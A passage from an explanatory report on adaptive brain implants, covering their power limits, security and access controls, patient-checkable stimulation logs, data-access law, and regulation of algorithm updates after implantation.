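By Nguyen and colleagues' own estimates, the controller uses more power than it saves on stimulation, although they present the low-power chip as a way to prevent this. The controller cuts stimulation power from 0.32 to 0.05 milliwatts but uses 0.52 milliwatts itself. The total of 0.57 milliwatts is 78% more than continuous stimulation needs without a controller. Even if the controller turned stimulation off completely, it would use more power than it saved. At this power level, better symptom control would have to justify the shorter battery life.

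The controller also takes its input from the firing of 80 individual simulated neurons, while a DBS electrode records the combined activity of many cells. Using the controller in a patient would require different electrodes or a version trained on a different signal.

Gupta and colleagues measured how much power their bandit algorithm used on real microcontrollers, with a simulated brain supplying the signals. Their best result was 82.2 milliwatts, compared with the 0.5 milliwatts they list for the Activa PC+S and 2.5 for the Summit RC+S. Much of the gap may come from their signal processing, since the microcontroller had to analyze 100,000 values for each one-second recording, while a Percept takes 250 samples per second. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a lower sampling rate could save power, but they haven't tested it.

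One of their simulations shows how local learning could respond to a user's veto. The user reported discomfort in round 75, so the algorithm dropped its preferred setting, and by round 111 it had settled on the second-best one. At the slowest processor speed, that would take about a minute and a half, without contacting a server or a clinic. A real patient would feel any other settings the algorithm tried in the meantime.

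Deep reinforcement learning uses larger neural networks, which are harder to fit on the device. Gupta and colleagues could not train a rival controller of this kind on their microcontrollers. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, Ravivarapu, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) shrank their controller from 65 to 33 megabytes by storing its numbers less precisely. That is still about 64 times the working memory of the smaller microcontroller Gupta and colleagues used. The controller also decides every 2 milliseconds whether to deliver a pulse, so it couldn't run on an outside unit with a half-second delay.

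All three groups tested their controllers only on simulated brains. Their power and memory figures are useful to engineers but are not evidence that a learning controller is safe or effective in a person.

For now, implants' limited power also protects users indirectly, because it keeps algorithms simple enough for a clinician to read and check. Timothy Denison, an Oxford engineer who helped develop several of these implants, said at the workshop summarized by Hwang and colleagues that current algorithms are often rudimentary because implants have so little power. More efficient chips will remove this constraint, so designers shouldn't rely on it for protection.

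For decoders that record from hundreds of electrodes, sending the data out can itself use too much power. Hasanvand, Khaleghi and Beguet (2026), in *Advancing Brain-Machine Interfaces*, write that links carrying 32 to 128 megabits per second are unsuitable for long-term use on an implant's battery. They propose an implant without a battery or a radio transmitter. An external reader would power it through a magnetic field and send out a radio signal, which the implant would reflect back with the data added. A user could presumably stop such an implant by taking the reader off, as patients could with the first spinal cord stimulators. This would be a good way to turn off a decoder, but losing power could put someone who depends on stimulation at risk.

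### What an intruder could do

Denning, Matsuoka and Kohno wrote about the security of neural devices in *Neurosecurity* (2009). In 2016, Pycroft and colleagues called unauthorized control of brain implants "brainjacking". *Security in Brain-Computer Interfaces* surveyed the field in 2019.

According to the Yale analysis *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, 2025), an intruder could steal or corrupt data, disable the device, or cause unwanted stimulation or movement. A disabled implant is worse than most disabled medical devices because repairing it may require surgery.

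The attacks on medical devices that they describe are demonstrations by researchers, such as a 2011 takeover of an insulin pump. They expect the main threat to the average patient to be opportunistic attackers with little skill, and expect prominent people to face more targeted attacks, but they don't estimate how often either would happen. They also imagine a mass attack that incapacitates key workers across a society. So few people have implants today that this scenario is hard to use as a guide for designing them.

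The harm an intruder could do depends heavily on the type of access they get. An intruder with the invented patient's own controls could pause her algorithm, turn off her stimulation or adjust it within tested bounds. One with her clinician's access could raise her upper limit as far as the firmware allows, which is 25.5 mA on a Percept. Clinician access therefore needs stronger protection than patient access.

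### Securing the connection

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorization | Strangers connecting, and users exceeding their role | A stolen login or a stolen phone |
| Encryption | Others reading data on the way | Misuse by the person or company meant to receive the data |
| Proximity requirement | Direct connections from far away | A nearby phone that passes on commands from the internet |
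| Switch for the internet link | Remote connections the user doesn't need | Anything that happens while the link is on |

Authentication checks who is connecting, and authorization determines what that person may do. Schroder and colleagues warn that older medical devices treat any access as authorized. They recommend giving each user only the access a task requires, for example one login that can only read data and another that can change settings from trusted devices. A read-only login would suit the invented patient's sister, whose role is to warn the clinic without changing anything. Patients should also be able to block a login and remove a lost phone from the list of trusted devices.

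Encryption is feasible even on a small power budget. Karageorgos and colleagues fitted it into their own processor while staying under a safety limit of 15 milliwatts. In their 2020 survey, none of seven earlier designs supported encryption. Schroder and colleagues reprint the survey and describe the seven as leading products on the market, but several were research designs, and the survey is too old to show what current implants do. Schroder and colleagues would require encryption only for data in transit, since a thief can't easily reach data stored inside a person's head.

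Error checking can't replace either. Afshar and colleagues used cyclic redundancy checks, which add a short code to each message so the receiver can tell if interference has garbled it. The code isn't secret, so it can't prove who sent the message or that nobody altered it on purpose.

Proximity used to be a strong safeguard because the person holding the programmer had to be in the room. The Percept's communicator still has to be within a meter of the implant. But once the nearby controller is connected to the internet, the person giving the commands can be anywhere. The doctors in Wuhan, for example, adjusted patients' stimulation during video calls. For risky changes, such as raising a stimulation limit, the implant could require the patient to do something physical, like holding the communicator against their chest.

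Schroder and colleagues also want patients to be able to turn off the internet connection through a phone paired over Bluetooth. The switch should leave the short-range link to the patient programmer working, because the patient needs that link to pause the algorithm. The internet connection should be off by default, since an implant needs an outside connection only to transfer data or change settings.

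### Remote care, emergencies and repairs

Each of these safeguards can also keep out someone who is trying to help. The five patients in Wuhan whose limits were too tight would have had to travel to the hospital if their implants had never accepted remote commands.

Remote care doesn't need a permanent connection, though. The patient could open a session that closes automatically after an hour, or sooner if she ends it. If the connection dropped partway through a change, the implant would return to its previous settings. The implant could store alerts, such as a warning that stimulation has been stuck at a limit all day, until the patient next connects, but a patient who rarely connected would get help later.

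Emergency access is harder because an unconscious patient can't approve a login. Schroder and colleagues' recommendations don't address this. One possibility is to bring back the magnet, but have it switch the implant from the algorithm to the fallback level (2.6 mA for the invented patient) instead of turning it off. A stray magnet or a malicious stranger could then do little harm, because her clinician has already tested that level. Emergency staff who needed to turn stimulation off could use a hospital programmer that can read settings and stop stimulation but can't increase any setting.

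Strong access controls also make repairs harder. Schroder and colleagues write that brain interfaces are designed to run for 12 to 15 years, during which a clinic may lose its login or a manufacturer may go out of business. If only the manufacturer can restore access, a patient could end up with a working implant that nobody can adjust. Schroder and colleagues want patients to be able to reset logins, but a reset that works over the internet could become the easiest way for an attacker to get in. It would be safer to require the patient and a clinician to be in the same room, with the programming device held over the implant. However, a patient who lost access while traveling would then have to find a clinic with the right equipment.

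### Control over a local algorithm

Running the algorithm in the implant keeps brain data local and removes the need for a constant connection, but whoever writes the firmware still decides how the implant behaves. Medtronic, for example, could keep the Percept's built-in algorithm disabled for years. A manufacturer could also write firmware that processes signals locally and uploads them later.

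Local processing doesn't make the input trustworthy. An artifact from walking misleads a threshold rule whether the rule runs on the device or elsewhere. Schroder and colleagues warn that someone could mislead a learned decoder by manipulating what its user sees or hears, without connecting to the device. They suggest that the decoder should stop and ask the user what to do next if it detects such interference.

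An algorithm that runs on the device can still change. Afshar and colleagues could replace their implant's firmware by radio in a few minutes, so a user who wants to stay in control also needs a say in updates.

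## Keeping a log the user can check

An algorithm inside an implant changes stimulation where nobody can watch it, so the user depends on the implant's records to find out what happened. A useful stimulation log holds four kinds of information:

- what the device sensed
- what it delivered
- which settings changed, and when
- whether the patient, the clinician, the algorithm or a software update changed them

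Designers can easily leave the cause of a change out of the log, because the implant works without recording it. Suppose the invented patient's stimulation stayed at 2.6 mA all Tuesday afternoon. She may have paused the algorithm and forgotten, or the implant may have detected a fault and gone to its fallback level. A clinician may also have switched her to continuous stimulation by mistake, as happened to one participant in ADAPT-PD. All of these produce the same flat line on a chart, but each needs a different response.

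A decoder needs a record that links each decoded command to the action that followed, like the traces GUARDIAN keeps for robot commands. But a full log from a speech decoder would be a transcript of the user's conversations, so by default the log should record stops, confirmations and errors, and keep the words only if the user wants them.

### What the Percept keeps

Medtronic's Percept implant keeps a record of daily life called the Timeline. According to Stanslaski and colleagues, the implant averages the power in one 5 Hz band over ten minutes when the patient is at home, and stores the averages for up to 60 days. A patient who visits the clinic every three months would therefore be missing about a month of data. *Medtronic Percept™ recorded LFP pre-processing to remove noise and cardiac signals* gives the same ten-minute interval for both the Percept PC and the rechargeable Percept RC.

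The clinician sees signal power and stimulation amplitude on the same time axis. In ADAPT-PD, clinicians could also see the share of each day that the signal was above, below or between the thresholds.

Patients can add to the record by marking up to four kinds of event, such as dyskinesia. A mark can save a 30-second power spectrum from 0 to 100 Hz, which is wide enough to help a clinician tell a movement artifact from a real beta peak. But the patient has to reach for the programmer first, and Medtronic warns in its scientific compendium that this delay makes a fall or a freezing episode hard to capture. The implant could avoid the problem by always holding the last five minutes of raw signal and saving them when the patient marks an event. At 250 samples per second and two bytes per sample, five minutes takes up 150 kilobytes.

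The clinician's tablet reads the data from the implant and exports them as a JSON file, a text format that other software can read. *Neural signal data collection and analysis of Percept™ PC BrainSense recordings* explains where in the file to find the ten-minute averages and their time stamps. An engineer could plot them in a few minutes. Most patients would need someone at the clinic to export the file, and then help with plotting the data.

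### What the RNS System keeps

The RNS System for epilepsy keeps several records that differ in detail. Sisterson, Wozny and colleagues (2020), in *A Rational Approach to Understanding and Evaluating Responsive Neurostimulation*, checked how complete these records were for 12 patients.

| Record | What it holds | Capacity | Average share of events covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings | 90 seconds from up to four channels | About four recordings | 3% |
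| Event List | Time, detected patterns and therapies for each episode | About 700 events between downloads | 73% |
| Neurostimulator History | Hourly and daily counts | 180 days of hourly counts, 10 years of daily ones; at most 255 events an hour | 85% |
| Activity Log | Totals since the last download | Unlikely to run out | Used as the reference |

The patients averaged 39.5 events an hour. At that rate the Event List fills in less than 18 hours, before the daily download that NeuroPace's *Current Patients* page recommends.

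The missing recordings skewed estimates of the detectors' accuracy. In the saved recordings alone, the detectors caught 52% of probable seizures on average and ignored 93% of other activity. When Sisterson and colleagues weighted the recordings by the more complete counts, the figures became 68% and 85%. The saved recordings had therefore probably understated how well the detectors caught seizures and overstated how well they avoided false alarms. The corrected figures are still estimates because they assume that the lost recordings resembled saved ones of the same type.

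The logs also showed that patients reached the daily limit on therapies on an average of 5.6% of treatment days, and one patient reached it on 28%. NeuroPace tells patients that they shouldn't feel the stimulation when the settings are right, so without a log, someone whose implant had used up its therapies by evening would have no way to notice.

### What a ten-minute average hides

Suppose the invented patient's clinician tries the fast single threshold mode, and a burst of noise pushes her amplitude from 1.8 to 3.2 mA for 30 seconds. The average for those ten minutes is:

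(30 × 3.2 + 570 × 1.8) ÷ 600 = 1.87 mA

The chart rises by 0.07 mA, too little for anyone to notice, although the user received more than three times the energy per second during the jump. If she felt a jolt and asked about it, her clinician would find no sign of it on the chart.

A worse case is an algorithm that switches between the two limits all afternoon, spending half its time at each. The average is 2.5 mA, close to the 2.6 mA she gets when she pauses the algorithm.

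Slow changes show up better in the averages. In dual threshold mode, the current takes seven and a half minutes to climb to the upper limit and come straight back down at the default ramps. If this happens within one interval, the average for that interval is about 2.3 mA. Her clinician would see that the current had changed, but not that it had reached 3.2 mA.

This arithmetic assumes that the implant averages the amplitude as well as the signal, as Busch and colleagues' label on one of their charts indicates. Other descriptions are less clear about amplitude. If the implant took one amplitude reading every ten minutes, it would miss a 30-second jump 19 times out of 20 and record it as ten minutes long the other time.

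### Recording every change

The implant could instead write an entry whenever a ramp starts or ends. Each entry needs 16 bytes to store the time, the old and new amplitude, the signal power, the side of the brain and a code for who or what caused the change. If the slow algorithm starts 200 ramps a day, the log grows by 6.4 kilobytes a day and reaches 384 kilobytes after 60 days.

The RNS, an older implant, already stores more than that. According to *Expert-Level Intracranial Electroencephalogram Ictal Pattern Detection by a Deep Learning Neural Network*, its recordings have four channels, each sampled 250 times a second at 10 bits per sample. A 90-second recording therefore takes up 112.5 kilobytes, and the four recordings the implant can hold take up 450 kilobytes.

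The fast mode needs more storage. After a ramp of 250 milliseconds, the algorithm by default ignores the signal for 550 milliseconds, then waits at least 200 more before it reacts, so it can make about one change a second. In the worst case, with two entries for each change, the log grows by about 2.8 megabytes a day. The implant could keep every change for the past two days and, for each minute of older days, keep only the highest and lowest amplitude, the number of changes, and the seconds spent at each limit. This summary would still show the 30-second jump a month later.

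### A daily summary

Few patients would read 400 entries a day, so the app should turn them into a short summary. The table shows what the invented patient might see on a day when her signal is too weak to cross the upper threshold.

| | Usual day | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Waking hours at the lower limit (1.8 mA) | 6 | 15.5 |
| Waking hours between the limits | 6 | 0.5 |
| Waking hours at the upper limit (3.2 mA) | 4 | 0 |
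| Changes by the algorithm | 40 | 2 |
| Changes by you, your clinic or an update | None | None |
| Faults detected | None | None |
| Events you marked | 4 pills | 4 pills; "stiff" 3 times, each time at 1.8 mA |

The summary counts only waking hours because beta power normally drops at night, and stimulation drops with it. Fifteen hours at the lower limit could also mean she had an excellent day and needed little stimulation. Her three "stiff" marks make it more likely that the threshold is too high, and she can call the clinic on Wednesday instead of waiting for her next visit.

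Ten-minute averages are detailed enough to show stimulation stuck at a limit. Busch and colleagues saw this fault in the Timeline chart, and the Berlin patients could have seen it too if their app had included the same chart. Stecher could have published such a summary alongside his account of falls and slurred speech, so that readers could judge how much the algorithm contributed.

### Whether the data would mislead or worry people

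*Researcher Perspectives on Data Sharing in Deep Brain Stimulation* (Zuk, Sanchez and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 23 people who work on adaptive DBS, 12 of whom raised concerns about whether others could use shared data. Several said that neural data are hard to interpret, or even useless, unless you know how and when they were collected.

If experts struggle with each other's files, a patient is unlikely to understand an unlabeled export. The file should include the units, the thresholds and limits in effect at the time, the algorithm's mode and software version, and any medication the patient recorded.

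Raw counts can also frighten people. At the average rate in Sisterson and colleagues' study, an RNS user would see about 950 events a day and might take them for 950 seizures. A neurophysiologist who reviewed 14,394 saved recordings from these patients found 4,827 probable seizure patterns, roughly one for every three recordings. An app could show confirmed seizures first and explain that most detections are brief and cause no noticeable symptoms.

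Some users will still check the summary every hour and worry about normal variation. They should be able to turn it off and receive only alerts, but their anxiety doesn't justify withholding the log from anyone who wants it.

A detailed log creates a privacy risk. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 91% of the researchers interviewed had concerns about data privacy and security, and one wondered whether recordings could become evidence in lawsuits. Such evidence could help or harm the user. The man who grabbed a waitress after his settings changed might have welcomed a record of when they changed, but someone in a custody dispute might not want a court to see three years of their brain signals.

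### Making changes to the log visible

A log is weak evidence if someone can quietly edit it. Engineers can make edits visible with a hash, a short code that a mathematical function computes from data of any length. Changing one digit of the data produces a completely different code, and nobody has a practical way to find other data that give the same code. In a tamper-evident log, the implant computes each hash from the new entry and the hash before it:

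new hash = H(new entry, previous hash)

Suppose an entry records that the algorithm raised the patient's amplitude to 3.2 mA at 16:02, and someone later changes the figure to 2.4 mA. The entry no longer matches its hash. If the person also replaces that hash, the next entry's hash no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

A person who controls the implant's software could recompute the whole chain in moments, so a copy of the latest hash must be kept somewhere they can't reach. The patient's phone and the clinic's computer could each save it once a day. If the log later produces a different hash for that day, the patient knows someone has rewritten or deleted part of it. A typical hash takes 32 bytes, and the implant needs to store only one an hour because anyone can recompute the others from the entries, so the hashes add only 768 bytes a day.

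The chain can't show that an entry was true when the implant wrote it. The manufacturer's own software writes the log, and a bug could make it record the 3.2 mA the algorithm commanded when the circuit delivered only 2.9 mA. The software could also skip an entry. In both cases, the chain would still pass verification.

Users have some reason to want a check by someone other than the manufacturer. For *Ethical implications of neurotechnology in industry-academia partnerships*, Parsons, Skolnik and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who had used neurotechnology, half of them with implants. Most supported partnerships between companies and universities, but they also recognized that these ties could unduly influence research and clinical decisions.

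An independent laboratory could run the same software in a spare implant, feed it recorded brain signals in a tank of salt water, and compare the log with the current it measures at the electrodes. This would catch errors that affect every implant of that model. To catch a fault in one patient's implant, a clinic could record the DBS pulses through electrodes on her skin for an hour and check that their amplitude rises and falls at the times shown in the log. Skin electrodes can't measure the exact current in the brain, but they can reveal whether the log omits changes or includes ones that never happened.

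### What patients get when they ask

RNS users do much of the work of collecting their data. They hold a wand over the implant every day, upload the results at least once a week, and swipe a magnet to mark a seizure. On its page for users, NeuroPace describes these steps as a way to inform the doctor. Under the terms of NeuroPace's *nSight Platform*, clinicians can view and print reports on patients who have designated them or their center, so patients have a say in who sees their data even when they don't see it themselves.

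In 2019, a person with an RNS implant posted on MyEpilepsyTeam about asking for its data. A NeuroPace representative brought a printout of a few seizures but nothing on the smaller spikes the implant had detected. A nurse practitioner later provided a report with eight days of spike data. This is one anonymous post, and practice may have changed since. But getting the data has also taken researchers some effort. Sisterson and colleagues received the original recordings from NeuroPace on an encrypted USB drive every three months and wrote their own software to extract the logs from the company's web pages.

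Research participants can have even less access. J. Galen Buckwalter, who is paralyzed, has 384 electrodes in his brain for a study at the California Institute of Technology. In The Record's *As scientists show they can read inner speech, brain implant ‘pioneers’ fight*, he says he can't get his own recordings. He needed a researcher's help to write a song based on the firing of his neurons, and the restriction could stall a project he has planned with a professor at another university. Participants in other studies told The Record that consent forms typically bar access. Caltech said it was evaluating his concerns.

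Many researchers would agree with Buckwalter. *Brain-computer interface (BCI) researcher perspectives on neural data ownership and privacy* reports a survey of 122 researchers, 58% of whom supported giving participants their raw neural data at the end of a study, although respondents also wanted limits on donating or selling the data. Manufacturers seem to get data more easily. Of the ten researchers in Zuk and colleagues' interviews who already shared data outside their team, four shared them with device manufacturers.

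### What the law gives an implant user

Several laws give people a right to copies of their data, but each covers different holders.

| Law | What the user can get | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, the US health-privacy law | A copy of the records a clinic or insurer uses to make decisions about them, normally within 30 days | Data that only the manufacturer holds for its own purposes; much research data |
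| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | A copy of personal data from any organization that controls them, normally within a month | National exceptions for research |
| EU Data Act | Data that a connected product generates and its maker can readily obtain | Written for connected products in general, so its fit with implants is untested |
| California's consumer privacy act, with SB 1223 | A copy of the personal information a business holds, and limits on the use of sensitive data | Health records under HIPAA; clinical trials |

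HIPAA is the most useful law for an American with a Percept. If her clinic has downloaded the Timeline and used it to set her thresholds, the Timeline is part of the records she can request. The clinic can't refuse on the grounds that the data might upset or confuse her. But the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) points out that HIPAA protects neural data only in the hands of health plans, certain providers, data clearinghouses and companies working for them. She probably can't use it to demand data still inside the implant. In a trial that includes treatment, researchers may also suspend access until the study ends if the participant agreed beforehand.

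In Europe, the GDPR also applies to data the manufacturer holds. It gives people a right to receive some data in a machine-readable format, so a printout of a few recorded seizures wouldn't always be enough. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, goes further in principle because it covers data from the product itself, and its preamble lists medical devices among connected products.

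American neural-data laws are less relevant to implants than they sound. California's SB 1223 adds neural data to the "sensitive personal information" in the state's existing consumer privacy act, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* explains. Law360's *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States* (2025) lists it with Colorado's H.B. 24-1058, Montana's S.B. 163 and Connecticut's S.B. 1295. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* reports that Vermont followed in 2026 and that Delaware's legislature had passed a bill that still needed the governor's signature at the time.

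*US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, Collins's (2026) testimony to Vermont's legislature, says that most of these laws amend consumer privacy acts and protect people who buy and use neurotechnology. Such laws fit a meditation headband better than a prescribed implant. The Record notes that state consumer laws don't cover research studies or clinical trials, so SB 1223 wouldn't help Buckwalter, even though he lives in California.

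The definitions also probably exclude the part of a log that records the stimulation delivered. *State of Mind* (Issar, Shugrue and Houghtlin, 2026) defines neural data as information obtained directly by measuring nervous system activity. The beta power that triggered a change in stimulation fits this definition, but the 3.2 mA that the implant then delivered probably doesn't. In California, this exclusion would have little effect on users' access to the log, because their right to a copy covers all personal information. However, the extra limits on how a company may use sensitive data would then cover the amplitude only if it counts as health information.

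Users may also be unable to enforce these rights themselves. The law firm Cooley (2026) found that state attorneys general would enforce most of that year's neural-data bills, but bills in Illinois and Vermont would also let individuals sue.

A July 2026 paper on implanted interfaces, summarized in Mass General Research Institute's *Strategies to Strengthen Data Privacy for Brain-Computer Interface Users*, lists individual control and unclear ownership among the remaining gaps. Better access rights alone wouldn't close these gaps for stimulation logs, because a right to a copy covers only what the implant has kept. Users can't recover a 30-second jump that the Percept has averaged away, or a seizure recording that the RNS has overwritten. The logging clause in the international standard for closed-loop devices would be a sensible place to require a record of every change and its cause.

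## Controlling changes to the algorithm after implantation

A log can show that an update changed the algorithm, but only after the change has happened. A manufacturer can change how an implant behaves without surgery, as Medtronic did when it made the Percept's dormant adaptive algorithm available. FDA's summary gives the dates:

| | Percept PC | Percept RC |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive feature on sale in Japan | May 2020 | November 2022 |
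| Adaptive feature on sale in Europe | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| US approval of the implant | June 24, 2020 | January 8, 2024 |
| US approval of the adaptive feature | February 20, 2025 | February 20, 2025 |

A clinician needed version 5.0 of the programming app to turn the feature on. The patient's app already contained the adaptive screens, which appear once it connects to an implant with the feature enabled.

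The FDA had left the disabled feature out of its earlier reviews of the Percept. For the 2025 approval, it reviewed software tests, checks that the apps worked with implants already sold, an electromagnetic interference assessment, and the ADAPT-PD results. Medtronic relied on older laboratory and animal studies because the hardware hadn't changed. That seems reasonable for a simple rule that stays within limits set by a clinician.

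Someone who agreed to surgery in 2020 didn't agree to an algorithm introduced in 2025. This is less of a problem with the Percept, because a clinician has to set thresholds and limits before the algorithm can run, and those visits are a natural time to ask for the patient's consent. But the decision isn't formally the patient's. FDA's summary describes the feature as "an optional tool for the clinician".

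The same approval included a new way to update the firmware of implants already in patients. Medtronic didn't need it to enable the algorithm, and first used it to bring older Percept PCs up to a version FDA had already approved. In the long run, the update method could matter more than the dormant feature, because a manufacturer that can replace an implant's firmware can also replace its algorithm.

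### Four kinds of change

| Change | Who approves it | Does anyone ask the patient? | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| New settings, such as a higher stimulation limit | The clinician, within ranges the regulator has approved | Usually, at a visit | Easy, if the clinic kept the old settings |
| A newly enabled feature, such as Percept's adaptive mode | The regulator for the country, then the clinician for the patient | In practice yes, because setup takes several visits | Return to continuous stimulation |
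| A replaced algorithm, installed as new firmware | The regulator, either for that update or through a plan approved in advance | Not necessarily | Only if the manufacturer lets the implant run the old version |
| An algorithm that keeps learning | The regulator approves how it learns, and nobody approves each change | Once, before it starts | Only if the implant saves earlier versions |

Stecher could leave adaptive mode when it stopped suiting him because continuous stimulation was still available. A patient whose algorithm is replaced with one they dislike may also be able to return to continuous stimulation, but they would not get the old algorithm back, even if it had worked well.

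FDA's account of the Percept's firmware updates covers which version goes to which model, but doesn't mention patient consent or returning to the previous version. Clinics may well ask for consent anyway, since the firmware comes with the clinician's app and the patient is probably in the room. Many updates are also unrelated to control, such as the 2023 change to the Percept's pump setting.

Changes to algorithms that keep learning are the hardest to reverse. Over months of use, a person learns to produce signals the decoder recognizes, while the decoder adjusts to the person. Restoring an earlier version of the decoder doesn't restore the habits the user had at the time. If the device stimulates the brain, its effects on mood or behavior may also persist after the software that caused them is replaced.

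### Changes the FDA approves in advance

A US manufacturer normally needs FDA's permission for each change that affects the safety or effectiveness of an approved device. A December 2022 law allows an exception through a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes when it applies for approval. If FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

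FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. FDA issued the current version in August 2025, with the same three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, including the results each change must achieve
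- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The guidance covers both updates that people prepare and changes that software makes by itself, so a plan could cover replacing the algorithm or letting it keep learning.

For example, the maker of a speech decoder could plan to retrain it every three months on new recordings. The plan might require the retrained decoder to make no more errors than the original on a fixed test. The company can release a decoder that passes. Releasing one that fails would deviate from the plan, which would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under the law. FDA could then have the devices seized or seek a court order.

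Plans for brain stimulators will probably be narrower. FDA encourages makers of implants to discuss a plan with the agency early. Percept's threshold rule doesn't learn, so the AI guidance fits a future learned controller better. A separate FDA draft covers devices in general, including those that need premarket approval, the strictest US route and the one the Percept took. For these devices, minor changes and manufacturing changes are generally suitable for a plan under the draft, according to JD Supra's *FDA promotes pre-approval for changes to devices, LDTs via PCCPs*. The law firm King & Spalding quotes the draft's advice that a plan contain "only a few, specific modifications".

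FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed that draft among the documents to finalize. Other countries may also adopt such plans. An international forum of device regulators finalized its own principles for them in August 2026, according to Al-Faruque's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (2026).

### Whether a plan could shrink the user's control

Suppose a patient likes to pause her algorithm for whole weekends, and a pause lasts until she ends it. Under a plan that allows it to "optimize the return to adaptive therapy", the manufacturer releases an update that ends every pause after 24 hours. Later updates cut this to 12 hours, then 6, then 3. A 48-hour pause that used to take one press now takes 16, some of them in the middle of the night.

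The manufacturer's test results might even improve. If the algorithm helps most patients, running it for more hours gives them more "on" time. All four updates could pass a protocol that measured only "on" time and side effects.

FDA's process has some protection against this. The agency has to find the device safe and effective with each planned change, so wording as vague as "optimize the return" should fail. StarFish Medical, a medical device developer, explains that the assessment must compare the changed version with the original and consider the combined effect of all changes. That would reveal the gradual shortening of the pause from unlimited to three hours, provided someone counts pause length as part of the device's performance.

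Patients have less protection from unexpected changes than FDA does. FDA recommends labeling that tells users the device has a change control plan, what has changed and how they will hear about future changes. It can also require some labeling and notices. But these measures only inform users and don't ask for their consent, and manufacturers can leave out trade secrets. FDA would know about the shorter pause in advance, while the patient might find out only after it took effect.

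The plans cover only changes that would otherwise need a new application. A manufacturer can make smaller changes with even less notice to FDA. It keeps its own records and, for a device with premarket approval, reports the changes to FDA periodically. Suppose an app update moves the pause button from the first screen to the third. The manufacturer might decide that this doesn't affect safety. FDA could disagree, since a stop control that is hard to find is less safe, but it might not hear about the change until the next report.

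Manufacturers could prevent most of this by testing control as well as symptoms. Before releasing an update, they would check that:

- pausing takes no more taps, works as quickly and lasts as long as before
- the patient can adjust stimulation over at least the same range
- the algorithm can't change any new part of the dose
- nobody new can change settings or receive data

An update that fails any of these checks should require a new FDA application and the patient's consent. This would slow some useful improvements, but a better artifact filter would pass all four.

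### Which rules bind a manufacturer

| Text | Force | What it offers the user |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Binding on AI in medical devices from August 2, 2028 | Someone must be able to override and stop the system |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Binding since February 2, 2025 | No subliminal or deceptive techniques that distort behavior and cause serious harm |
| US law on change control plans | Binding | A manufacturer that uses a plan must keep to it |
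| FDA guidance on those plans | Advice | Information about changes |
| FDA guidance on implanted brain interfaces, 2021 | Advice | Better testing of devices for paralysis or amputation |
| UNESCO recommendation on neurotechnology, November 2025 | Advice to governments | Principles such as autonomy, informed consent and mental privacy |

The AI Act's oversight article comes closest to a right to pause. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or similar control that brings it to a safe state. This is almost specific enough for an engineer to use as a specification for a pause command and a fallback mode.

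But the Act doesn't require that the patient control the stop button. The organization using the system assigns oversight to people with suitable training, which for an implant probably means clinicians. A manufacturer could plausibly comply by providing a stop control that only the clinic can operate. The Act's preamble also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so Percept's threshold rule probably doesn't count as AI, though a learned controller or a speech decoder would.

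The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products will also start a year later than originally planned, on August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026. Cooley explains that device models already on the market by then can stay on sale without the new duties until their design changes significantly. A large algorithm update could therefore bring an older implant under the oversight rules, which gives its manufacturer a reason to make the update early or describe it as minor.

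These duties could still change before 2028. Members of the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices out of the Act's main requirements, and Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that the devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the obligations that go with it. The industry group MedTech Europe says the Council's position prevailed instead, so both the AI Act and the device regulations apply. The group plans to raise the matter again when the EU revises its device regulations. A Commission proposal from December 2025 would already make those regulations the main framework, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). A designer planning an implant for the 2030s shouldn't rely on the oversight article alone.

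The Act's ban on manipulation already applies, and the preamble mentions brain interfaces as a possible means of manipulation. The preamble also allows for lawful medical treatment, so the ban is unlikely to help a patient whose approved stimulator makes her impulsive.

The nonbinding texts protect a user even less during an update. FDA's 2021 guidance covers bench tests and clinical trials, and it doesn't apply to DBS for Parkinson's disease. A patient can't enforce UNESCO's principles against a manufacturer until a government writes them into law.

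Proposals for new European law are also vague on this point. Jotterand, Pouliquen and colleagues, in *Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain-Computer Interfaces*, point out that the EU's device regulation deals only with safety and performance. They want the Commission to:

- revise that regulation according to the risk each device poses
- include brain interfaces in a planned Biotech Act
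- separate treatment from enhancement in law
- add protection of the mind and of "identity integrity" to fundamental rights

Identity integrity, as its proponents define it, means protecting both a person's psychological continuity and the brain and body it depends on. None of the four proposals includes a pause, a veto or a consent requirement for updates. A court might one day interpret identity integrity to include a right to such controls, but an engineer can't test an update against that principle.

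A duty of loyalty would be easier to apply. In *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions*, Farahany and her colleagues propose that AI in brain interfaces should have to act for the user's benefit, as a doctor or lawyer must, and have enforceable duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. The patient with the three-hour pause could then ask whom the change was meant to benefit. The manufacturer would have breached the duty if it shortened pauses to improve its usage figures, but the case would be harder to decide if it did so because patients kept forgetting to resume treatment.

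### When the manufacturer stops supporting an implant

Users can also lose control because updates stop. Second Sight made the Argus II, a retinal implant for blind people. A camera on the user's glasses sent images to a wearable processing unit, which passed power and data to 60 electrodes on the retina. The magazine IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that the company had stopped making the device in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. More than 350 people had the company's implants.

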